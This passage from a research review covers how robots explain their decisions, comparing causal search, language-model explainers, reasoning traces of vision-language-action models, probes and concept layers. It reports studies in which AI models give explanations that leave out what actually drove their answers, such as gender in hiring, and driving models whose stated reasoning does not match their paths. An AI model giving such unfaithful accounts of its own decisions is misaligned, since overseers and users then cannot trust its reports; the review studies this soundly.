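Few nurses want to read a log full of lines like on(syringe, tray), so some robots pass the log to a language model, which writes an explanation in English. The model may give the wrong reason even when every predicate in the log is true and means what its name suggests. Alternatively, an ordinary program can compute the reason, with or without a language model to put it into words afterwards.

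*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. Its robots follow behaviour trees instead of plans but keep a similar symbolic record of facts, actions and when these changed.

### Finding causes in a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree is a chart of checks and actions that a robot works through from left to right, again and again. Its endpoints are conditions, which check whether something is true, and actions, which report that they have succeeded, failed or are still running. The branching points determine what runs next. A *sequence* runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed. A *fallback* runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that doesn't fail. One pass of the syringe task could look like this:

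```
sequence
  fallback
    condition: open(bin)?
    action: open the bin
  action: pick up the syringe
  action: place the syringe in the bin
  action: close the bin
```

If the bin is open, the condition succeeds and the robot moves on to the syringe. Otherwise, the condition fails and the fallback runs the next branch, which opens the bin.

Love and colleagues wrote a program that turns such a tree into a causal model, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Every branching point, condition and action gets one variable for whether it ran and another for the result it returned. Each action also gets a variable for what the robot chose to do. The program takes the arrows between these variables from the tree, but an engineer has to specify which facts each condition or action reads or changes, and how the facts affect one another.

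The program answers questions of the form "why A and not B?" by searching this model:

1. It restores the values that the variables had at the moment in question.
2. It picks out every variable that could have influenced A.
3. It changes one of them and recalculates everything that depends on it.
4. If the result is now B, it records the variable's real value as a reason for A.
5. If no single change produces B, it tries pairs of changes, then larger groups, up to a set limit.

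Suppose the nurse asks why the robot opened the bin instead of leaving it alone. The search finds five reasons: the bin wasn't open, the check for an open bin failed, that check ran, the fallback ran, and the sequence ran. All five are correct, since the robot would have left the bin alone if any of them had been different, but only the first would help the nurse.

None of the five mentions the robot's empty hand. The engineer presumably put the bin before the syringe because the robot needs an empty hand to open the bin, but the tree records only the order. A planner's action model would also include the reason, by listing an empty hand as a precondition for opening the bin.

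### Changing one variable and asking why

To test the program, Love and colleagues devised a measure called target recovery. They run a simulated robot twice, changing only one variable at the start, so any difference in the robot's behavior must come from that variable. They then ask for an explanation of the first point where the runs diverge and check whether it names the variable they changed.

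The first test used 450 randomly generated combinations of small trees and facts, which gave 1,800 pairs of runs. In 1,113 pairs, the change made no difference to the robot's behaviour. In the other 687, the program named the changed variable every time.

The second test used a simulated robot that leads a memory exercise. The robot shows a sequence of symbols, the user repeats it, and the robot decides whether to continue, repeat the sequence, encourage the user or stop. Its tree has 33 nodes and its state has 26 variables, including the user's attention, memory, reaction speed and frustration. Love and colleagues changed these four variables one at a time, for example by reducing attention from 0.8 to 0. The robot's behaviour changed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the program identified the cause in all 196.

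They then gave the same job to two language models, the 14-billion-parameter phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received descriptions of the task and the tree, the engineer's causal knowledge, the full record of the run and some examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason and the other for several, each with the change that would have led to a different outcome.

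| Explainer | Named the changed variable | Cited a variable that doesn't exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | never | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 runs | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 runs | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 runs | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 runs | 23.8 s |

Some of the invented variables resembled real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for UserEngagement. Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", corresponded to nothing in the task. A program could prevent both kinds of error by letting the model write only names from a list, much as Albinhassan and colleagues let their model write only applicable actions. The model could still choose the wrong name from the list or give the right name a wrong value. When DeepSeek-R1 named a genuine cause, it gave the correct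 value 58% of the time with the first prompt and 21% with the second.

### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The program's perfect score follows almost directly from its design, because changing the variable back is one of the changes it tries, and it reports every change that works. The score still shows that the program does what its designers intended on trees of many shapes, but it is little evidence of whether a person would get a useful answer. In the memory exercise, the program returned 9.7 reasons on average and as many as 37. For the user with no memory, the average was 18.6.

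A language model limited to one reason can easily give a correct one without naming the variable that the researchers changed. A fairer test is whether the model's reasons appear anywhere in the program's list. With the single-reason prompt, 59% of DeepSeek-R1's reasons did, and 4% of phi4's. These scores are still poor for an explanation that someone might act on. However, the test treats the program's own list as the correct answer, so the program could not score worse than the language models.

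Both language models were small enough to run on one graphics card and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Results like these can become outdated quickly, as the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues showed. Nobody seems to have repeated the memory-exercise comparison with a leading model, so the 53% is best read as a result about small models that answer from one long prompt.

Love and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of language-model agents, each handling part of the job, might do better. They expect that such a chain would still invent facts and answer slowly, but they didn't test this. An agent with access to the tree could also rerun it with one fact changed and observe the result. The agent would then be doing the causal search itself, and the reason to believe its answer would be the rerun rather than the model's account of it.

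Other limits concern the program. Love and colleagues think the biggest is probably that everything must be deterministic, meaning the same state always leads to the same result. They met this condition in the simulation by fixing the random noise in the user's answers. A real gripper sometimes slips, so a statement such as "if the bin had been open, the syringe would now be in it" would be only probably true.

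Like explanations computed from a planner's action model, these explanations are also only as good as the engineer's causal knowledge, and the program cannot include a cause that the engineer left out. In the memory exercise, this knowledge matched the simulated user's rules because the researchers wrote both. In one of their examples, the robot ends the exercise because the user's frustration is 0.8, but it would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower. The simulated user's frustration is known exactly, but a real patient's would have to be estimated, so the explanation could accurately describe why the robot made its decision and still be wrong about the patient.

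Target recovery also covers only one kind of question. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a collection of questions people would ask a robot, the largest category (21.4%) is about the details of how the robot did the task, and the next largest is about what else the robot can do. People also asked for reasons, but they only sometimes named the alternative they had in mind, and the program can't start without a named alternative.

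### Tests on a real robot and with a larger model

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest follow-up and comes from an overlapping group. The researchers created 20 situations in a studio apartment with a TIAGo, a wheeled robot that assists people at home. They blocked its path, left it plugged into its charger or gave it a faulty plan, among other things. Because they had caused the problems themselves, they knew the right answers without relying on any explanation program. Three versions of each task and three wordings of each question made 180 cases.

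The HEXAR system has a separate explainer for each of the robot's five modules. If a module has failed, HEXAR sends the question to that module's explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer. The researchers compared HEXAR with running all five explainers and merging their answers, and with a single language model given all the logs. Every language model in the study was phi4.

| Method | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Named the cause with nothing false | Average time |
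|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen explainer (HEXAR) | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model, all logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they disagreed on only about 1% of the judgments.

Given only the logs, phi4 did far better here than in the memory exercise, probably because many of the faults show up clearly in the log, whereas a user's poor memory affects the robot's choices through several steps. The false statements often came from information irrelevant to the question. For example, when the robot couldn't move because it was charging, the merged answer gave the right cause but falsely added that the plan had been wrong.

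Two of HEXAR's five explainers are language models that read a smaller set of records, so its lead doesn't come only from replacing language models with computed reasons. The single model did about as well as HEXAR on the modules those two cover. It had the most trouble with the skill of asking a person for help, which HEXAR explains with a causal model like the one for behaviour trees. So a computed cause helped with the most complicated module, and giving the language model less to read seems to have helped too.

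The answers were mostly accurate when the task was easier and the model larger. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), Argenziano, Umili and colleagues gave GPT-4o the PDDL files and the plan of a simulated vineyard robot and asked what the robot had done, was doing and would do next. They converted each answer back into grounded predicates and compared these with the states in the plan. They scored soundness, the share of stated predicates that were true, and completeness, the share of true predicates that the answer stated.

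| Question about | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The present | 99% | 67% |
| The past | 96% | 80% |
| The future | 88% | 58% |

Low completeness is not a fault here, since people don't want to hear every predicate in a vineyard. The high soundness is encouraging, but soundness measures whether the stated facts were true, not whether they were the robot's reasons for acting. "I am opening the bin because the patient is asleep" would score perfectly on soundness if the patient was asleep. A second copy of GPT-4o converted the explanations into predicates, so its mistakes also affected the scores.

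Newer models already write explanations of plans. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write 72 explanations for construction and farm work, and focused on fitting the tone and level of detail to the reader. Their system treats the planner as a black box, so its explanations can't draw on how the planner found the plan. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses language-model agents to read the complete log of a failed run, find the first failure and work out whether the run recovered from it, but the runs come from software agents, not robots.

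In all these tests the language model explains decisions that something else made. When the language model itself wrote the goal, there is no tree to search, and the robot can only ask the model why it chose that goal. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of this kind in much the same way as target recovery, by changing one thing in a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the applicants' genders. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave misleading accounts of what had influenced their answers to medical questions and questions about social bias.

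*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models what would have changed their answer. They tended to propose changes so large that a different answer was hardly surprising, and when they proposed small changes, the answer often stayed the same. The causal search avoids both problems because it tests every change and starts with the smallest. If a robot's language model has assigned a syringe to general waste, its claim about what would have made it choose the sharps bin deserves little trust until someone has tested that change.

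### Leaving the language model only the words

In a more cautious design, a program computes the content of the explanation and the language model puts it into English. HEXAR's explainer for help requests works this way when a request fails. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design in a planning assistant for cases where no plan can meet all of a user's goals. A symbolic program looks for conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be met together, although the rest can be if the user gives up any one. In the paper's example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to an evening match. If the parent asks how to find time for cooking, the program returns the match as the goal to give up, and the language model writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

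A language model also has to translate the parent's question into a formal one. If it gets that wrong, the program will correctly answer a different question from the one the parent asked, and the polished wording of the answer will make the mistake harder to notice. Translating goals has the same weakness.

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) measured how the content of an explanation changes when a language model rewrites it, in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of categories and relations, with rules from which a program can draw conclusions. In their experiment, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of metal computer-drive cases, and the robot left a case to the person whenever it was unsure. A program recorded how long each of 18 runs took, how many inspections it involved and how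 often the robot was unsure. It then worked out which runs were faster or shorter, and which were typical.

Another program collected the differences between the runs in each of the 153 possible pairs and joined them into a text at one of three levels of detail. These texts are accurate but tedious. The researchers then used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, to shorten and simplify each text while keeping its meaning. Readability in the table is the Flesch score, which is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences.

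| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

At 150 words a minute, the average text at the highest level of detail takes twelve minutes to read aloud, and the rewritten version takes less than one. The rewriting didn't always work. One 4,876-word text became a 941-word list that was even harder to read than the original.

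Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues take the similarity scores as evidence that the rewriting preserved the meaning. But the score only compares how often each word occurs:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the lists of word counts for the two texts, leaving out common words such as "and". "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" contain the same words, so they score a perfect 1. A rewrite that reversed every comparison could therefore do as well as a correct one. The researchers also read through the explanations for unexpected content and reported no such reversals, but the scores don't rule them out.

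Cutting 1,789 words to 132 also removes most of the facts, and the language model determines which ones are lost. When the researchers asked for still shorter versions, the medium-level explanations shrank from 110 words to 63. If an omission could mislead someone, it would be safer to have a program select the facts and give the model only those.

Rewriting doesn't fix a misleading symbol either. In this ontology, the "cost" of a run is the number of times the robot was unsure. In the language model's explanation, one plan is "cheaper" and "costs 0", which a factory manager would take to be about money. The explanations also only compare runs. The manager can learn from them that the robot was unsure three times, but not why.

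*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to turn failure reports from walking and flying robots into explanations. The reported accuracy of about 94% measures how accurately the robots interpreted and carried out commands, not how accurate the explanations were.

The comparison Argenziano and colleagues used for scoring would check the wording better than similarity would. If the program gave closed(bin) as the reason for opening the bin, but the language model wrote that the bin was open, converting the sentence back into predicates would expose the contradiction before the nurse heard it. The conversion can also go wrong, and it would have to capture the "because" as well as the facts. When the two versions differ, the robot can insert the program's reason into a fixed sentence, such as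 "I opened the bin because it was closed", without using a language model.

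## Explanations from purely neural robot policies

A vision-language-action model keeps no record of grounded predicates, so a program has no facts or preconditions it can use to compute the reason for an action. To get explanations, engineers can instead train the network to write out its reasoning before each movement, or train a small program to read predicates from the network's internal activity.

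At their best, these methods would describe behavior that a symbolic plan can't. For example, a network can say that an arm is taking the long way round a patient's face, which the six predicates of the syringe domain can't express. Nobody has to define predicates, build classifiers or write action models in advance. And because one network produces both the words and the movements, its text could in principle explain choices that a planner leaves to the controller, such as how hard to push on a lid.

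Some developers already offer such explanations. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo writes reasons for its chosen path, and the company's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) presents the model as a tool for transparency and safety audits. An auditor could rely on those reasons only if they were related to how the model chose the path.

### What a reasoning trace contains

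A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it acts. For robot arms, the usual version is embodied chain-of-thought, in which the text has fixed parts. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network restates the task, writes a plan, names the current subtask, chooses a short movement command, notes what is visible, and then produces the movement. For the syringe, a trace might read, "The bin is closed. I have to open it first. Move the gripper to the lid."

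Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models, whose traces are simpler. Each trace contains a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre, and a command from a fixed list, such as "yield" combined with "keep lane". The model then outputs the car's path as a series of waypoints.

They distinguish functional traces from faithful ones. A trace is functional if writing it improves the model's driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the path. A functional trace can be unfaithful, so better driving doesn't show that the text is a reliable explanation.

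### Two senses of faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues also distinguish two ways for a trace to be faithful. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the trace is a cause of the action. To test it, someone overwrites part of the trace and sees whether the action changes to match. If z₃ is the command and a is the path, the condition for overwriting the command is

p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

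Here o is the camera image, z₁ and z₂ are the description and the justification, and "do" means that a person has replaced the model's command with z₃′. If someone changes the command from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right, even though the image still suggests going straight.

Behavioural faithfulness only requires the parts to be consistent with each other. For example, the path should match the command, and the command should follow from the justification. A program can check this on ordinary recordings without overwriting anything.

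A trace can be consistent with a robot's movement without causing it, because the network can produce the text and the movement separately from the same image. Suppose a network sees a closed bin, and one part of its computation moves the arm towards the lid while another writes, "The bin is closed, so I am opening it." The two match every time, but if an engineer changed the text to "The bin is open, so I am picking up the syringe", the arm would still go to the lid. A mismatch does show that the trace was not mechanistically faithful, because the movement would have matched the text if the text had controlled it.

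Taken literally, the formula is too strict for any working robot. Its right-hand side leaves out the image, and "keep lane" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends. A robot with a symbolic planner would also fail to meet it, since its *pick* skill needs the camera to find the syringe. It is more reasonable to require only that the trace determine which manoeuvre the robot carries out, while the image supplies the details.

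### Testing the traces of driving models

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving came with better reasoning. They compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is trained to favor those that earn higher rewards. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasoning and whether each text fitted the scene.

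The later version often predicted a more accurate path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse, which shows that a model can learn to drive better without getting better at explaining its driving. Its sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reasoning also improved, so the two were at least partly related, but comparisons like this can't establish causes.

The group then trained its own driving model and scored its traces on five tests of consistency:

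1. Does the description fit the image?
2. Does the justification fit the description?
3. Does the command fit the justification?
4. Does the path fit the command?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

The last test detects cases where the car follows its command exactly but doesn't do what the justification calls for. A trace counts as consistent overall only if it passes all five tests. The table gives results for about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

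| Reward in reinforcement learning | All five tests | Description fits image | Path fits command | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and consistent trace | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding consistency as well as accuracy made the path error only about 4% larger than rewarding accuracy alone. But even the best of these models drove a path that didn't fit its own justification in more than a quarter of the scenes.

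The overall score combines truth and faithfulness. The first test measures truth, by checking whether the description fits the image. A model that misreads the scene and then drives according to that misreading fails this test even though its explanation is faithful, as was the explanation from the syringe robot that mistook a clear plastic lid for an open bin. The two tests that involve the path are better evidence about faithfulness, and the model without reinforcement learning passed them 60.1% and 43.2% of the time.

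Gemini 3.1 Pro, an AI model, did the scoring. Foutter and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of four people on 100 traces, and it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the test. That is about as well as the people agreed with each other. A more serious problem is that Gemini also labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio, the smaller model that gave the reward for consistency. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to meet Gemini's criteria.

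Training on consistency also can't show that the text has come to cause the path. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, the reward can increase because the text now controls the path, or because the model has become better at writing text that fits a path it computes in some other way. They also tried a reward based on swapping in different reasoning, which is closer to the mechanistic definition, but overall consistency was 43.9%, about the same as when they rewarded accuracy alone.

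### Sixty-six hazards

Changing the scene is a harder test than reading ordinary reasoning traces. Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini edit a hazard into each, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming car in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. A sensible driver would change both the reasoning and the path. Gemini judged whether each model did so, and whether the reasoning explained the change in path.

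| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both, and they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on expert-like reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

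The best result, 7.6%, is five of 66 scenes, and the others are three each. A difference of two scenes is too small to show that training for consistency helps with hazards. In the separate columns, the best model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes but its reasoning in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that its reasoning had not dealt with. If Gemini judged those scenes correctly, the hazard influenced the path in a way that the reasoning text doesn't show.

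None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, and Foutter and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of driving ability. But people most want an explanation during rare events, which is also when the patterns a network learned in training are least likely to happen to make its words match its movements.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan and colleagues used a more direct test on a robot arm. They stopped the model partway through its trace, forced it to produce a movement at once, and compared that movement with the one it would have made after finishing:

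AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

A is the movement after the full trace, and Aᵢ is the movement after only the first i parts. The double bars mean the sum of the differences between the numbers in the two movements. If AFᵢ is near zero, the later parts of the trace made almost no difference to the movement. A larger value means the movement depended on them.

The value was notably low when the model skipped its reasoning altogether. Duan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the model started out as OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that acts without writing any reasoning. The model seems to have kept that ability through the later training.

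Their main aim was to make such robots faster. The original method needed about five seconds for each step, most of it spent writing. The plan changed by only 8.4% on average from one step to the next, so they had the robot reuse old text and write the parts in parallel. In the fastest version, the robot moves without waiting for its reasoning to be up to date. This cut the time per step to 0.7 seconds, and average success in simulation rose from 70.3% to 77.5%. But AF was generally lower, meaning the movements depended less on the reasoning. A nurse reading the trace on this robot's screen would also sometimes see reasoning from an earlier moment.

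A large AF is weaker evidence than a small one, because it shows that the text affected the movement but not that the effect matched the text's meaning. If "open the bin" and "pick up the syringe" both shifted the arm slightly to the left, the text would influence the movement without explaining it.

### Choosing the movement that fits the words

A robot can also check its own movements against its text. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the text was usually more reliable than the movements. The model wrote correct plans for every task of the kind it had trained on, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. In one example, it wrote that it had to pick up the soup and then grasped the cream cheese.

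They added a check that works like this:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It produces several different movement sequences for that step.
3. A simulation predicts the result of each sequence.
4. A separate vision-language model compares the results with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

The check raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. On tasks that required new combinations of learned skills, the robot did up to 15% better than with earlier methods.

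It also changes what the text explains. The words may still have little influence on the arm inside the network, but the vision-language model picks a sequence by comparing it with the words. Different words could therefore lead to a different choice, as long as one of the candidates carried them out. "I chose this movement because it should end with the soup in my hand" is then a faithful account of the selection. It doesn't explain why the network proposed those candidates, and it can be false if the prediction is wrong. In the simulated experiments, the predictions came from extra copies of the simulator, but a hospital has no exact copy of its wards in which to test movements.

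Developers may not keep readable traces. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that text is too coarse for controlling movement, because a step such as "finish the first subtask" stays the same through many short movements and contributes little to any one of them. The paper's model reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into words. A second copy of the network has to be able to use those numbers, which keeps them useful for control but doesn't make them readable. On two real robots, average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5, a leading model without this kind of reasoning.

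### Reading predicates out of a network

Even a network that writes nothing may represent facts that a person would recognise. A network passes information through a series of layers, and at each layer its activity is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a very simple program that tries to read a fact from that list:

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the network, and W and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, so each entry of ŷ estimates the probability that one grounded predicate is true. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers keep the probe simple so that its accuracy reflects information that is already easy to extract from the network, rather than what a more powerful probe could compute.

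Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. They defined 224 grounded predicates about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about the robot's actions. One of the action predicates, should-move-towards(plate), describes something close to a subgoal. They trained two probes at each of the network's 33 layers, one for the object predicates and one for the action predicates. A program with access to the simulator supplied the correct value of each predicate.

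Most layers gave accuracies above 90% for both kinds. Lu and colleagues had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order. They then sent the readings to DIARC, a symbolic program that tracks a robot's beliefs. This in effect gives a purely neural robot a symbolic log without changing how it moves. DIARC can detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer, and an operator can scroll back through the predicates after a task.

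The accuracies are less impressive than they look. In all ten tasks, the robot moved a black bowl to a plate, and everything except the two bowls started in the same place. Lu and colleagues think this lack of variety made probing much easier. High accuracy was also easy to reach on predicates that rarely change. They removed any predicate that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training images, but kept one that was true in 5% of images, for which a probe that always answered "false" would be right 95% of the time.

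They also collected only successful runs, five for each task, so the probe for grasped(bowl) was never trained on runs in which the robot missed the bowl and failed. Like the camera-based classifier that learns to detect closed fingers, it could have learned a shortcut that only a failure would expose. The labels for should-move-towards have a similar weakness because they come from a rule about where the robot should go next. When the robot is heading somewhere else, the probe may output the rule's target instead of the network's.

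### A fact in the network that doesn't reach the arm

A more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect probe, is that information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) tested for this in *STAGE* by holding the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changing only the instruction. For example, "pick up the black bowl" might become "pick up the ramekin". If the instruction controls the arm, the next movement should usually change.

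To measure the change, they compared the seven numbers that make up each movement:

D = √ Σ ((aᵢ − aᵢ′) / σᵢ)²

where aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the numbers before and after the change, and σᵢ is how much that number usually varies. Rewording an instruction also shifts the movement a little, even when the meaning stays the same. Jin and colleagues therefore counted a movement as changed only if D was larger than in 95% of such rewordings.

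| Model | What changed in the instruction | Examples | Movement changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Name of the object | 600 | 6.8% |
| OpenVLA | Object described by its position | 600 | 7.7% |
| OpenVLA | Combination of conditions | 600 | 7.0% |
| OpenVLA | First step or order of steps | 400 | 4.8% |
| Octo | Name of the object | 600 | 42.7% |
| Octo | Object described by its position | 600 | 37.5% |

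By design, the test counts about 5% of rewordings as a change. By this measure, OpenVLA responded to a request for a different object barely more often than to a reworded request for the same object.

The network nevertheless encoded which object the instruction referred to. When the instruction named the object, a linear probe identified it perfectly, as expected, since the word was in the input. An instruction such as "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl" is a more informative test because the network has to combine the words with the image. In 100 test examples where neither the words alone nor a mismatched image was enough to identify the new target, the probe still recovered it every time, but the robot's movement changed in only 6% of them.

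A single movement may not reveal much if both objects lie in roughly the same direction. Jin and colleagues looked at the 44 name changes in which the directions differed by more than 45 degrees, and OpenVLA's movement changed in only 4.5% of them. They also let a version of OpenVLA run for 20 steps on 300 pairs of instructions. It approached the newly named object in 69.7% of runs with the new instruction and 79.7% of runs with the old instruction, so asking for that object didn't make the robot more likely to approach it.

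Jin and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with another. If the copied activity controls the arm, the arm should behave as if it had received the other instruction. Copying activity at one layer changed the movement in 7% of 100 examples. But changing the instruction itself did so in only 8%, so there was almost no effect for the patch to reproduce. They call the experiment preliminary and don't conclude that the network ignores the information.

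A probe can correctly identify the target without explaining why the arm moves. Suppose the probe's output indicates that the target is the syringe on the left, and the arm moves left. The output may match both the nurse's request and the scene, while the arm is moving left because it usually did so in training. The only way to find out is to change the request and see whether the arm moves differently.

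Octo's results show that models differ greatly in how closely they follow instructions. Octo and OpenVLA both date from 2024, and newer models may follow instructions more closely, so the figures for OpenVLA may not hold for neural robots in general.

### Making the decision depend on the concepts

One way to ensure that the readable facts matter is to compute the decision from them. The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they built for a planner that scores possible paths for a car. They replaced the trained network's last layer, which had produced the scores, with a classifier for concepts that people understand and a new layer that computes the scores from the classifier's output (Kenny, 2024). They trained these two layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. On a large driving benchmark, the car drove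 as well as before.

Motional gives "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist" as examples of the concepts, which a dashboard can show while the car drives. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes it for MIT's news office.

When a car has more than one safety system, watching it stop correctly doesn't reveal which system was responsible. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes a test on a private track in which a driver at first believed the car had stopped because it had taken account of a cyclist. The stop had in fact hidden a problem in the planner.

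The case for mechanistic faithfulness is much stronger for CW-Net than for a probe, because CW-Net's concepts are the input to the layer that scores the paths. Changing the output for "Close to Cyclist" could therefore change the scores, whereas removing a probe would not change the network's output.

Even so, the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. If the classifier passes on graded scores, a small difference in the score for "Close to Cyclist" could carry information about something else, such as a wet road, and the dashboard wouldn't show it. The classifier can also learn shortcuts, as any classifier can. Nor can the dashboard show why the network classified a cyclist as close.

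This design also loses the free vocabulary that made neural explanations attractive, because an engineer again has to choose the concepts in advance and the car's explanations can use only those. Unlike a symbolic planner, CW-Net still has no action model. It can show which concepts affected a decision, but without preconditions it can't explain why one action had to come before another.

### Fitting a symbolic model from outside

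Engineers can also learn symbolic rules from what happens when the network acts, without examining its internals. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) works out this approach in detail, and Kambhampati and colleagues later cited it in support of symbols as a shared language. The user supplies a list of concepts, each with a classifier, and asks why the system didn't follow some other plan. The method needs a simulator or another model of the task in which to try out actions.

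If the user's plan fails, the program looks for a missing precondition:

1. It finds the first action that fails and lists the user's concepts that were false at that moment.
2. It samples similar situations in which the same action works.
3. Whenever the action works while a concept on the list is false, it crosses out that concept.
4. It gives one of the remaining concepts as the reason.

Suppose the nurse asks why the robot didn't put the syringe straight into the closed bin. Three of the nurse's concepts are false at that moment: "the bin is open", "the curtain is drawn" and "the lamp is on". In the simulator, the robot manages to put a syringe into a bin when the curtain is open or when the lamp is off, but never when the bin is closed. The robot can therefore answer that the bin has to be open.

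If the program rules out every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure. This is a useful safeguard that free-text reasoning traces lack, since a language model can always produce another sentence. With too few samples, though, the curtain might stay on the list by chance. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence level for each explanation and withhold any below a threshold.

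When the user's plan would work but cost too much, the program learns minimum costs instead. In a modified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a skull. The program explains that walking left fails because the skull is in the way. It also explains that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the whole original plan costs 20.

These answers describe the task. They also explain the system's choice if the system decides by reasoning correctly from the same model of the task, as Sreedharan and colleagues assume it does. A vision-language-action model isn't guaranteed to decide this way. If it opens the bin first only because it learned that sequence in training, it's true that the bin has to be open, but that isn't why the robot opened it.

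### When a neural network carries out a symbolic subgoal

Much of this evidence also applies to robots with symbolic subgoals, because a neural network often moves their arms too. For example, a planner can have a sound reason for choosing holding(syringe) as the next subgoal and pass the words "pick up the syringe" to a network like OpenVLA. The arm may still go to a scalpel because one usually lay in that spot during training. The planner's explanation would then be faithful to its choice of subgoal but would not reliably explain the arm's movement.

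The tests by Wu, Li and colleagues support the same conclusion, since their model's written plans were right but its movements were often wrong. Writing those plans as predicates would not by itself have made the robot grasp the soup. NS-VLA, the vision-language-action model with an added symbolic plan, did almost as well on long tasks with that plan switched off.

How easily a robot can depart from the planner's subgoal depends on how the planner controls it. If *open* and *pick* are separate skills, each with its own program or network, the planner chooses which one runs. A *pick* skill that has never learned to open anything can't open the bin, but it may still reach for something else when its input is the syringe. If one general network carries out every subgoal, both the action and the object depend on how closely the network follows its instructions.

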